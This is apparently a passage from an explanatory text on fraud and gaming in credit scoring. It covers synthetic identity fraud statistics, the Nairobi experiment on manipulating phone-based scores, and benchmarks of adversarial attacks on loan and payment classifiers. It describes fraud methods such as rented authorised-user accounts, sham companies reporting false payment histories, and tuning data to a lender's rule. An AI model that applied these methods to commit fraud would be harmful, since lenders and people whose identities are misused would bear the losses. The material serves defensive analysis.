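Lenders rarely check directly whether an applicant exists. They rely on features that real borrowers tend to have, such as a credit file, old accounts and a record of paying on time. A rented authorised-user account can supply some of these. ID Analytics, a firm that sold fraud-detection services, estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities used one. Fraudsters can build the rest of the record by making payments themselves.

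In the earlier example of a stable blanket, the payment record was safe to use because a person could improve it only by paying. That reasoning fails here because the fraudster keeps the goods they pay for, so building a record through small purchases may take little beyond fees and effort. The bank's record of those payments is accurate, but repaying small debts is not good evidence that someone will repay a large one if they took on the small debts to qualify for it.

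File age fails because fraudsters can wait, and they can wait on many files at once. Suppose it costs d to create an identity and m a month to maintain it, and that after T months the fraudster can steal L(T). The fraud pays when

L(T) > d + mT.

If maintaining a synthetic identity costs a hypothetical $50 a month (m = $50), requiring two more years of history adds $1,200 to the fraudster's costs. The consultancy Auriemma put the average loss per synthetic identity at more than $15,000 in 2016, so the requirement would deter few fraudsters. Honest newcomers would also have to wait the two extra years for a loan. A longer history can make the fraud more profitable, since lenders offer higher limits to customers with good records.

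Some fraudsters fake a credit history instead of waiting to build one. The group charged in 2013 set up sham companies that reported false payment records and backdated account openings to the credit bureaus. Applicants usually cannot change what a lender reports, but this group could because it was also posing as the lender.

Good credit scores give lenders limited protection once someone has built such a record. TransUnion's *Auto Fraud Losses Higher Among Those in Traditionally Better Risk Tiers* (2025) links synthetic identities and credit washing to higher losses on car loans, even in credit tiers that lenders traditionally consider less risky.

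### Where the best-known figures come from

The most repeated claim is that fraud models miss 85 to 95 percent of synthetic identities. It comes from an ID Analytics study subtitled *How synthetic identities are beating your defenses*. The firm identified applicants who were probably synthetic, then estimated how many of them traditional fraud models had failed to flag as high-risk. Those models were built to detect identity theft.

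So the figure does not measure how many synthetic applicants get past all of a lender's checks, or how many a default model would accept. It also depends on ID Analytics' method of identifying synthetic applicants. The calculation leaves out any that the method missed, and it counts real people wrongly identified as synthetic as failures of the other models. The company had a commercial interest in showing that existing defences were inadequate. The Federal Reserve's three papers on the subject repeat the estimate and do not independently measure how many such applicants standard models miss.

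The claim lost its context as it spread. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed White Paper Looks at Synthetic Identity Payments Fraud* (2019) gives the percentage without naming ID Analytics. The headline of PYMNTS's *The Fraud That 85 Percent Of Fraud Detection Systems Miss*, an article based on an interview with an executive at the payments-security firm GIACT, changes a share of applicants into a share of detection systems.

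Auriemma, which advises lenders, also estimated that synthetic identities cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016. At $15,000 each, that would mean about 400,000 cases. The estimate leaves out car lenders and merchants' losses on store cards. Auriemma attributed "up to" 20 percent of credit losses to this fraud, but the summary graphic in the Federal Reserve paper omits "up to". The paper also does not explain how Auriemma separated synthetic losses from other bad debt, which lenders find difficult to do.

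The consultancy McKinsey described synthetic identity fraud as the "fastest-growing" financial crime in the United States, and the Federal Reserve papers repeat that description without giving a growth rate. An earlier ID Analytics study, described in Banking Exchange's *Synthetic identities still pose significant risk*, found that the number of synthetic identities was falling while their average fraud rate had more than doubled since 2010. Whether the problem was growing therefore depended partly on whether one counted the identities or the fraud committed with them.

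### Exposure and attempted fraud in 2025 and 2026

TransUnion regularly publishes an estimate of lenders' *exposure*, the total credit available to suspected synthetic identities. The estimate covers car loans, bank credit cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans, but TransUnion does not disclose the formula. The June 2026 figures come from Help Net Security's *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* (2026), which summarises a later TransUnion report.

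| Date | Total exposure | Car loans |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| End of 2022 | $2.7 billion | $1.6 billion |
| End of 2023 | $3.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
| End of 2024 | $3.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| End of 2025 | $2.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| End of June 2026 | $2.4 billion | $1.5 billion |

These are potential losses, not money lenders have already lost. The estimates can also change after publication. TransUnion (2025) put exposure at the end of 2024 at $3.3 billion, but its 2026 report gave $3.1 billion for the same date.

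The fall since 2024 could mean that lenders are catching more synthetic applicants. TransUnion suggests that fraudsters may instead be moving to less prepared industries, such as healthcare and telecommunications. They may also have become better at avoiding TransUnion's formula, which would lower the total because it includes only the identities TransUnion suspects.

TransUnion's $2.4 billion is an estimate of credit at risk on a particular date, and Auriemma's $6 billion is an estimate of losses over a year, so the lower figure is not evidence that the fraud has declined. The gap still shows how uncertain the estimates are, because TransUnion's is smaller even though it includes car loans and Auriemma's does not.

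SentiLink's *Identity Theft Hit a Record 6.12% of Applications in Early 2026* (2026) counts fraud attempts instead of money. Synthetic identities appeared in an average of 0.64 percent of more than 170 million applications to banks, lenders and telecom firms in the first half of 2026, a rate the company described as relatively flat. SentiLink flags applications as they arrive, so the figure includes fraudsters whom lenders later refused.

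Other data suggest rapid growth. According to Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8x in 2025*, synthetic identity fraud became the third most common type of fraud recorded by the data firm LexisNexis, whose figures come from transactions on its own anti-fraud platform. Some of the increase could reflect clients getting better at recognising the fraud, because losses that lenders used to call bad debt would not have been counted as fraud.

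TransUnion, SentiLink and LexisNexis sell fraud detection tools. Their data is valuable because they see large numbers of applications and credit records, but outsiders cannot easily check their methods.

### Agreeing on what to label

A shared definition would let lenders label cases consistently and compare their results, but it is hard to settle on one. *The State of Synthetic Fraud*, by Socure, another fraud-detection firm, describes how early definitions widened to include real people who alter their own details to hide a criminal past or poor credit. Someone who changes a digit of their SSN to get a car may intend to keep paying for it. A model trained on these people and organised fraudsters under a single label may predict neither group well.

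A lender that records the loss from an invented identity as fraud can search for other accounts using the same SSN, address or phone number. TransUnion's *Synthetic Identities Gain Power From the Trust Organizations Give Them* recommends sending collections outcomes back to the teams that build fraud and credit models, because otherwise "credit models learn from an incomplete label".

The evidence for this remedy is mostly the reasoning of industry experts, and the Federal Reserve papers do not test how much consistent labels improve a model. A shared definition in itself does little harm to people with thin files. But if a lender assumes that every debtor it cannot find was synthetic, it will label some real people as frauds, and its next model may wrongly flag applicants who resemble them.

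### Checking details with the Social Security Administration

The SSA can check whether a name, date of birth and SSN belong together, which a lender cannot tell from a credit file. Its original verification service, which began in 2008, required the person's written consent and usually took several days. A 2018 law required the SSA to build an electronic version, eCBSV (electronic Consent Based SSN Verification), which began rolling out in 2020. The applicant consents electronically, and the lender learns in real time whether the details match the SSA's records.

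Checking an applicant's name and SSN against the SSA's records is much harder to manipulate than a credit score, because waiting and paying on time won't attach an invented name to a child's SSN in those records. The check could also help honest people with thin files, since someone with no credit history can still have matching details.

But eCBSV has several limits:

- It checks new applications, not existing accounts, so synthetic identities already in a lender's portfolio can stay there.
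- Only financial institutions and firms working for them can use it. A fraudster can still try a phone company or a medical provider.
- Honest people can fail the check. A customer who applies as "Bob" when the SSA knows him as "Robert" may produce a mismatch and have to sort it out.
- Someone who steals a real person's full details will pass.

Because of the last limit, experts told the Federal Reserve that they expected some fraudsters to return to ordinary identity theft. That might still help lenders' models, because victims of identity theft can complain, and their complaints create labels. SentiLink found identity theft in a record 6.12 percent of applications in the first half of 2026, which is consistent with that shift but does not show that eCBSV caused it.

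The Federal Reserve's 2020 paper appeared as eCBSV was starting and reports experts' optimism, not measured results. TransUnion's exposure estimate rose by about half between 2021 and 2024, after the service had begun. This does not prove that eCBSV failed, since exposure might have risen further without it.

### Linking applications to one another

Fraudsters who create many identities tend to reuse details such as SSNs, phone numbers, addresses and devices. *Link analysis* is a search for applicants who share these details. The group charged in 2013 used 1,800 mailing addresses for more than 7,000 identities, or about four identities per address. A fraudster could give each identity its own address and phone, but each identity would then cost more. Link analysis therefore works best against the large operations that do the most damage.

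A single lender sees only some of the links between accounts and known synthetic identities. One service provider told the Federal Reserve that it looked for these links by comparing accounts across hundreds of institutions, but the paper gives no detection rate. Lenders may hesitate to share such information because they worry about privacy law and helping competitors. Some are also unsure which kinds of fraud data they can share with legal protection.

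Shared details can also be innocent. Relatives often live at one address, and people in a shelter may use the same one. The Federal Reserve warns that relying on a short credit history alone could disadvantage immigrants and people who have recently left poverty or prison, and recommends combining several kinds of evidence. FF News' *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* reports that public data can help reveal invented people, but recent immigrants may also have few public records.

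The number of honest people affected depends on the false-alarm rate, which firms seldom publish. A credit union told the Federal Reserve that its machine-learning tool had flagged about 85 percent of synthetic applications in early tests, but the 2020 paper does not report how many real applicants it also flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool with that detection rate wrongly flags 2 percent of real people. If 0.64 percent of applicants are synthetic, as in SentiLink's data, then out of 100,000 applications the tool would flag 544 synthetic identities and 1,987 real people. Nearly four out of five flagged applicants would be genuine.

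A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would turn away far more honest applicants than fraudsters. It could instead ask flagged applicants for more proof of identity, which would delay the honest ones but let most of them through. If the model treats a short credit history as suspicious, people with thin files will face these checks more often.

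## Phone data and borrower behaviour in Kenya

In many developing countries, most people have no credit file, so some lenders score them by how they use their phones. *Digital credit* is a small loan that a borrower requests and receives by phone, often through an app that turns records of calls, texts and app use into a credit score. Anyone who learns the scoring rule can easily change many of these records. Three economists ran an experiment in Nairobi to measure how much people would change them, and built a scoring rule that accounts for the changes in advance.

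### Scoring people by their phones

M-Shwari, Kenya's first digital credit product, opened in 2012 and scored applicants by their use of mobile money. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2019) reports that more than 68 similar products followed within a few years and that 27 percent of Kenyans had taken out a digital loan.

The same paper tested whether phone records predict default. A South American telecom company moved 7,068 prepaid customers to plans that gave them about $30 of credit a month, and 11 percent of them fell more than 15 days behind. The researchers turned these customers' earlier call and text records into about 5,500 features, such as how erratic their usage was and whether it followed a monthly cycle. The fifth of customers that the phone models rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth rated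 safest. Among customers with a credit file, the phone models had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models that used the file. The phone models did about as well for customers with no file. The company had accepted people with all kinds of credit history to learn about their risk, so selective labels were a smaller problem than they are for most lenders.

Websites collect similar data. In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Tobias Berg and colleagues studied more than 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. A model using a few simple features, including the type of device, the email provider and the time of day, predicted default with an AUC of 0.696, slightly better than the credit bureau score's 0.683. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.736. A customer trying to manipulate these features could get a new email address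 for almost nothing, but a more expensive phone may cost more than the purchase.

Both studies show that these features predict default when people use phones and websites for their own purposes. Neither tested what people would do if they knew which features counted. Some borrowers try to find out. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent months working out how one lender approved loans, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

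### The experiment in Nairobi

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones, working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. Each participant answered a survey and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features, including calls, texts, app use, location and battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to how the app classified them. The average payment was similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya, about $4.80.

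Every Wednesday the app offered a new task. Participants had to opt in before they saw the details, so the type of task could not affect who took part that week. The tasks were of three types:

- In a control week, participants received a fixed payment and did not have to do anything. These weeks showed how people naturally used their phones.
- In a simple week, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. (A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.) A few tasks deducted money instead.
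- In a classification week, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner.

For the classification weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each person either a standard rule or one that accounted for manipulation costs. They also randomly chose who would see the formula. Those who did learned how much each behaviour would earn and could try different amounts in a calculator with sliders. The researchers used at most three features in each rule to keep it readable on a small screen.

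### What people changed for a cent

The simple weeks gave a direct measure of how easily people could change each feature. The table shows how much each behaviour changed in a week for every extra US cent the app paid per action.

| Behaviour the app paid for | Change per week for each cent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 24.5 | 16.1 |
| Weekend calls with people not in the contact list | 1.2 | 0.9 |
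| Missed outgoing calls | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Missed incoming calls | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| People called during working hours | 0.5 | 0.3 |

An extra cent per text produced 24.5 more texts, a little under half of the 55 that the researchers give for a typical week. An extra cent per person called raised the number of people called by only 0.5. The first response is about 49 times the second, but the units differ, and one more text is a smaller change than one more person to call.

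The estimate for texts is also imprecise. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported the same figure with a p-value close to zero. The 2025 version accounts for correlation between weeks of data from the same person, and its standard error is too large to rule out zero effect. The evidence is much stronger for the behaviours taken together, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis that payment affected none of them (p < 0.001).

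### Fitting a rule to the behaviour it will cause

The researchers' rule adds up weighted features:

score = α + β′x

Here x lists the person's features, β lists the weights and α is a constant. A higher score is better for the person, unlike with the default scores used earlier.

Suppose the rule pays β for each text. Sending d more texts than usual costs a person ½cd² in money and effort, where c measures how hard it is to change the number of texts they send. The cost of one more text is cd, which rises as the person sends more. They stop when this cost equals the payment, so cd = β and d = β/c.

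The same reasoning works for several features at once. The costs become a matrix C, with each feature's own cost on the diagonal. The other entries record whether changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. A person whose natural behaviour is x chooses new behaviour x* to maximise

α + β′x* − ½(x* − x)′C(x* − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives β = C(x* − x), and therefore

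x* = x + C⁻¹β.

The cost estimates from the experiment roughly match the changes observed in the simple weeks. For texts sent, the estimated c was about 0.035, so a payment of one cent should produce 1/0.035, or about 29, more texts. The observed change was 24.5. For people called during working hours, c was 1.70, which implies about 0.6 more people, and the observed change was 0.5.

A standard regression fits the weights to natural behaviour x. The cost-aware rule fits them to the behaviour that the weights will themselves produce, by choosing α and β to minimise the average of

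[ y − α − β′(x + Cᵢ⁻¹β) ]²

where y is the correct score for the person. As in strategic classification, the lender commits to a rule knowing how people will respond. The small i shows that manipulation costs differ between people. In the experiment, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

These differences between people cause most of the loss in accuracy. If some people send 60 more texts and others send no extra texts, the lender can no longer tell who naturally sends a lot of them. If everyone sent 29 more, the lender could subtract the same amount from every score and rank people as accurately as before.

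### A worked example with two features

In this invented example, a lender predicts income from two features, the number of texts a person sends and the number of people they call. Each feature is measured in standard units, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. Before anyone responds to the rule,

income = 2.5 × texts + 2 × people called + noise

where income is measured relative to the average and the noise has a variance of 1. Texts are the better predictor, but they are cheap to fake. Half of the applicants never change their behaviour. For the other half, c is 0.25 for texts and 1 for people called, so weights of β₁ and β₂ lead them to raise texts by 4β₁ and people called by β₂. Their scores then rise by 4β₁² + β₂².

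A standard regression finds the weights 2.5 and 2. Those who respond gain 29 points, and the average squared error jumps from 1 to 421.5. With the best constant for each pair of weights, the error after people respond is

(2.5 − β₁)² + (2 − β₂)² + ¼(4β₁² + β₂²)² + 1.

The first two terms are the information lost by moving away from the natural weights. The third is the error from not knowing who has changed their behaviour. The total is smallest when β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 1, so the better predictor gets half the weight of the other.

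| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on people called | Average squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 2.5 | 2.0 | 421.5 |
| Retrained once on the changed behaviour | −0.19 | 1.46 | 10.2 |
| Retrained again | 2.62 | 1.77 | 458.0 |
| Texts dropped, the other weight adjusted for costs | 0 | 1.18 | 8.4 |
| Cost-aware rule | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

The cost-aware rule would also have an error of 7 if nobody responded, compared with 1 for the standard rule. A lender that adopts it gives up accuracy on its existing data for protection against behaviour it has not yet seen.

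### What disclosing the rule cost

In the experiment, the standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The cost-aware rule still added 0.542 cents for each outgoing call but cut the penalty for each text sent to 0.107 cents. It ignored incoming texts and subtracted 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a behaviour that was somewhat harder to change.

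People who did not see the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Across all the targets, 61 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. When people saw the formula, 75 percent went in the rewarded direction, although most individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The researchers measured the gap between what each person received and what they should have received given their actual income or other trait. The table gives the typical error for all targets combined, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap.

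| Condition | Standard rule | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, applying the rule to natural behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Classification weeks, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Classification weeks, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23 percent, from $3.78 to $4.64. If a lender switched to the cost-aware rule when it disclosed its formula, its error would rise by only 9.3 percent, from $3.78 to $4.13. The 2020 version of the study put this second increase at about 8 percent. Both versions use the standard rule's error when the formula is hidden as the baseline. Compared with the cost-aware rule's error when hidden, the increase is about 11 percent.

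With the formula shown, the cost-aware rule's error was $0.51 lower than the standard rule's, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was $0.19, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

The behavioural model predicted the cost-aware rule's error well, at $4.02, but greatly overestimated the standard rule's error, at $7.78. People may not have exploited the standard rule as fully as the model assumed. They had only a week for each task, although the researchers had discussed with them how to change each kind of behaviour when they joined.

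### How well the result applies to lending

Nobody in the experiment borrowed money. Participants kept whatever they earned, so in one way their incentive was closer to a fraudster's than to an honest borrower's. But they did not risk prosecution or a bad credit record, both of which would discourage a real fraudster from manipulating their phone data. The model also leaves out causal features, such as savings.

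Phone data barely predicted some of the traits to begin with. Björkegren and colleagues reported in 2020 that a three-feature rule, tested on people left out of the fitting, explained 1.8 percent of the variation in income and 0.4 percent in intelligence scores. At that level, paying everyone the same average amount would have produced an error only about 1 percent larger than the income rule's. Disclosure raised the standard income rule's error by about 3.5 percent, so the disclosed rule may have been less accurate than a flat payment, which uses no phone data and cannot be gamed.

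Other targets closely resembled phone behaviour. Of the eight, one was the number of texts a person sent in their first week and another was the number they said they received. Two more were indexes built from calls, texts and the number of people contacted. The 2020 version found that three features explained 62 percent of the variation in phone activity. Rules for such targets put large weights on features that are easy to change, so these targets may account for much of the cost-aware rule's overall advantage.

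Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also selected targets partly because the standard and cost-aware rules for them were sufficiently different, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They acknowledge that this tends to pick out rules more sensitive to manipulation. The 23 percent figure is therefore more useful as evidence that disclosure can be costly than as an estimate of the cost to a lender.

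### Secrecy, retraining and dropping features

Lenders often rely on secrecy, and it worked in the experiment. When the formula was hidden, the standard rule's error was only slightly higher than it would have been if participants had behaved naturally. But the participants could not study a hidden rule for months, as the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards did.

When people work out a rule, lenders usually retrain the model on recent data. In the two-feature example, retraining once cuts the error from 421.5 to 10.2, because the new rule puts almost no weight on texts. People then stop sending extra texts, so texts look informative again in the next round of data, and the second retraining goes back to giving them a large weight. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a three-feature case, with numbers chosen to show how bad the damage could be, and the rules were still swinging back and forth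 after 1,000 rounds. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the cost-aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

A lender can reduce the swings by keeping data from all earlier rounds. In a simulation from the 2020 version, this cut the squared error from 3,961 to 8.4 after two retrainings, and to 2.1 after a hundred. The cost-aware rule reached 1.9 without any retraining. Two retrainings may be acceptable for a spam filter, which gets its labels quickly, but a lender has to wait for loans to default before each one and loses money while it waits.

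Another approach is to drop every feature that people can easily change, but this throws away useful information. In the example, leaving out texts raises the lowest possible error from 7 to 8.4. In simulations with the Kenyan data, this approach sometimes left no behaviour that predicted the target well enough to use. The stable blanket, described earlier, is a more selective version that doesn't require estimates of how hard each feature is to change.

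The cost-aware rule needs cost estimates, but it can still work when they are wrong. In another simulation from 2020, the researchers doubled the assumed costs and ignored any links between features. The error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, still far below the standard rule's 3,961. To see whether a lender could avoid an expensive experiment, they also asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The predicted costs had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. Even so, in a simulation of the disclosed income rule, using the predicted costs reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 using the measured costs. The predicted costs made almost no difference for the intelligence rule.

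### When gaming reveals something about the borrower

Manipulation can make a prediction more accurate if the people who find it easy are the ones the lender wants. Suppose organised people are more likely to repay and also find it easier to follow a complicated scoring rule. A feature that only they can change will then distinguish them from other applicants more clearly after they manipulate it. In a simulation in the 2020 version, manipulation improved even the standard rule for this reason. The cost-aware rule improved further because it can put more weight on such features.

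To use this effect, a lender has to know how the ability to game a model is related to repayment. In Kenya, people who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 percent easier to change their behaviour, but the experiment could not show whether they were better at repaying loans. In lending, gaming could also be linked to worse repayment, since people who plan never to repay have the most to gain from faking the features.

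### The duty to give refused applicants reasons

Laws that require lenders to explain their decisions limit how much they can keep secret. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. The reasons must be the main ones and reflect what the lender actually considered. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough, and a lender that refuses someone because of their phone use has to say which part of it counted against them.

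However, a US lender does not have to publish its formula or, under the official commentary on Regulation B, describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A refusal notice therefore reveals much less than the experiment in Nairobi, where participants saw the exact weight on every feature. The experiment compared only full disclosure with none, so it does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by naming a few features.

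The loss could still be substantial. When the formula was hidden, people in Nairobi mostly changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. For some features, a stated reason for refusal is enough to show applicants the right direction. An applicant who learns that a short credit history counted against them can tell that a longer one would help, even without knowing the feature's weight. Someone who collects refusal notices from many applicants could learn which features matter most, even if each notice names only a few.

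## Testing which loan and payment features an attacker can change

The experiment in Nairobi measured how far people would change their phone use when researchers paid them to. Simulating an attack is cheaper. Researchers take recorded loans or payments, let a program alter the features until the classifier's decision changes, and count the successes. The count depends heavily on which changes the program is allowed to make. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked the same model on the same loans under different rules, and the average number of usable successes ranged from 3.7 to 2,832.3.

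### Why some changes to a loan record are impossible

Many of these attacks come from image recognition, where a program can shift every pixel slightly and still have an image. In a loan record, some values determine others. If a borrower repays P dollars in t equal monthly instalments at a monthly interest rate of r, then

instalment = P × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A hypothetical loan of $10,000 at 1 percent a month for 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14 (10,000 × 0.0143077 / 0.43077, since 1.01³⁶ is about 1.43077). Suppose the model would accept this borrower if the instalment were about $10 lower. A program could lower it in two ways.

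| Record | Amount borrowed | Instalment in the record | Instalment from the formula | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10,000 | $332.14 | $332.14 | Yes |
| The program lowers only the instalment | $10,000 | $322.18 | $332.14 | No |
| The borrower asks for $300 less | $9,700 | $322.18 | $322.18 | Yes |

The lender calculates the instalment, so no applicant could submit the record in the middle row. A test that counts this record as a successful attack is reporting a weakness that nobody can exploit.

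Other rules work the same way. A borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. A payment card has one brand, but a program that treats the brand as a set of numbers may make it nine tenths Visa and one tenth Mastercard. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports that small changes cut a credit model's AUC by about 10.6 percent when each feature was kept within a plausible range. The invalid loan record above would pass a range check because $322.18 is an ordinary instalment.

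A borrower also cannot directly edit what a credit bureau reports or the risk grade a lender assigns. A realistic test therefore needs a list of the features an attacker can change, as well as rules for what makes a record valid.

### Datasets, models and protocols

Zeng and colleagues used four public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Bad cases | Contents | Rules for a valid record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
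| CCFD | 284,807 | 0.17% | Anonymised card payments | None |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | Online payments | One value per category, no negative amounts |
| LendingClub | 1,340,968 | 20% | Loans, repaid or defaulted | The instalment formula, limits such as open accounts ≤ total accounts, one loan term |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Simulated card payments | One value per category, ranges for amounts and locations |

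The researchers used a tenth of each dataset, tested on a fifth of that subset, and repeated every experiment with three random seeds. This left about 26,800 loans in each LendingClub test set but only about ten frauds in each CCFD test set, so the CCFD results vary greatly from run to run.

The first model was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and is a common choice for fraud detection. The second was a neural network with two hidden layers. The third was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of the first two and a logistic regression.

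The perturbation budget let the program change each of the model's inputs by at most 0.1, which for a numerical feature is a tenth of its standard deviation. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of $9,000, for example, the program could raise or lower any of them by up to $900.

The main attack, CAPGD, uses the neural network's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each feature would most increase the model's error. The program takes ten steps. The researchers ran it under three protocols:

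- With no constraints, the program may change any feature and may produce invalid records.
- With filtering, the program makes the same changes, and the researchers then discard the invalid records.
- With built-in constraints, the program repairs the record after every step. For loans, it recalculates the instalment from the amount, rate and term. For payments, it sets the largest value in each category to 1 and the others to 0.

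They ran the last protocol twice, once with every feature open to change and once with a *mutability mask*. The mask is a list m with a 1 for each feature that an attacker could plausibly change and a 0 for each of the others. If Δ is the change that the attack proposes, each step becomes

new record = repair( limit( old record + m × Δ ) )

where "limit" keeps the total change to each feature within the budget.

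### From 3.7 valid successes to 2,832.3

The table gives the results for the undefended neural network. An attack is a valid success if it changes the model's prediction and the altered record obeys every rule. PR-AUC measures how well the model ranks bad cases above good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of bad cases, which is 0.20 for LendingClub and 0.035 for IEEE-CIS.

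| Protocol | LendingClub: valid successes | LendingClub: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: valid successes | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 |
| No constraints | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0.0 | 0.075 |
| Filtering | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0.0 | 0.433 |
| Built-in constraints, all features | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Built-in constraints, mutable features only | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

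On the LendingClub loans, the unconstrained attack fooled the model easily but hardly ever produced a possible loan, because it changed the amount, the rate and the instalment separately and only luck would make the new values fit the formula that links them. Filtering out the impossible loans removed nearly all of the altered records, so the model looked almost as good as it did without an attack. Recalculating the instalment after every step let the attack keep searching among loans that obeyed the formula.

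Adding the mask increased the number of valid successes, even though it left the program fewer features to change. Judging by the published rates, the program changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the mask, so it needed only the features that borrowers control. Without the mask, about 27 percent of those changes were invalid, probably because the program broke rules that the repair did not cover, for instance by raising the number of open accounts above the total. The mask freezes credit bureau data, so the program could no longer break such rules.

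The 2,832.3 successes include every changed prediction, not just bad loans that a lender would now accept. Because the attack is designed to make each prediction wrong, some of the changes may have turned good loans into predicted defaults, which no borrower would want. The model was also weak before the attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.308, not far above the 0.20 of a random ranking.

### Why the mask suppressed the attack on payments

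On the IEEE-CIS payments, the mask cut valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3 and left the model almost as accurate as without an attack. According to Zeng and colleagues, this is because much of the information that predicts fraud in these data is in fields the payment firm controls, so a payer who can change only the transaction details has little influence on the score. The mask had a milder effect on the Sparkov data, where valid successes fell from 17.0 to 13.0.

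The budget may explain part of the IEEE-CIS result. The model stores a card type as a 1 in the column for that type and a 0 in the others. With a budget of 0.1, the program can only lower the 1 to 0.9 and raise a 0 to 0.1, and the repair then restores the original card type. If the columns hold plain ones and zeros, as the study's description suggests, the program could never switch a payment to another card type, although a fraudster can do so by using another card. The low count therefore shows that small changes to amounts and other numbers rarely worked, but it is weak evidence about larger changes.

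### Which models and defences held up

Decision trees have no gradient for an attack to follow, so the comparison of model families uses Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that worsen the prediction. Each table cell gives the PR-AUC without constraints, then after filtering.

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.728 / 0.728 |
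| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
| LendingClub | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost was the worst of the three models with no constraints and the best after filtering. On LendingClub, the best model changed from XGBoost to the ensemble. But on the three datasets with rules, the neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores without any attack, so choosing a model after filtering is probably much like choosing the one with the best ordinary performance. Neither set of scores shows which model best resists an attacker who makes only valid changes to mutable features, and the study reports no such test for XGBoost on its own.

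The researchers used built-in constraints and the mask to compare defences for the neural network, and they included the ensemble in the comparison. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Range check | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| LendingClub | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

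*Adversarial training* adds attacked records to the training data with their original labels. If small changes to a feature can reverse the prediction, training on those records makes the model rely on that feature less. This defence did best on all three datasets. On LendingClub, the adversarially trained network scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended network did without an attack. The undefended network may therefore have been poorly fitted, in which case some of the gain had little to do with resisting attacks.

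The range check moved any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. The attack changes a value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely pushes an ordinary value past the limit and the check has little to correct. On the payment data, the check made the results worse, perhaps because very large amounts are a sign of fraud and the check reduced them.

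### What TabularBench adds

*TabularBench*, an earlier benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), tested attacks only on defaulted loans that the model had correctly flagged, so every successful attack makes the model score a bad loan as good, rather than a good loan as a default. It froze 19 features that LendingClub controlled. The benchmark covers more than 200 neural-network models on five tasks. Its LendingClub results for five network designs follow, as the percentage of defaulted loans that each model flagged.

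| Network | Standard training: before attack | Standard training: after attack | Adversarial training: before attack | Adversarial training: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
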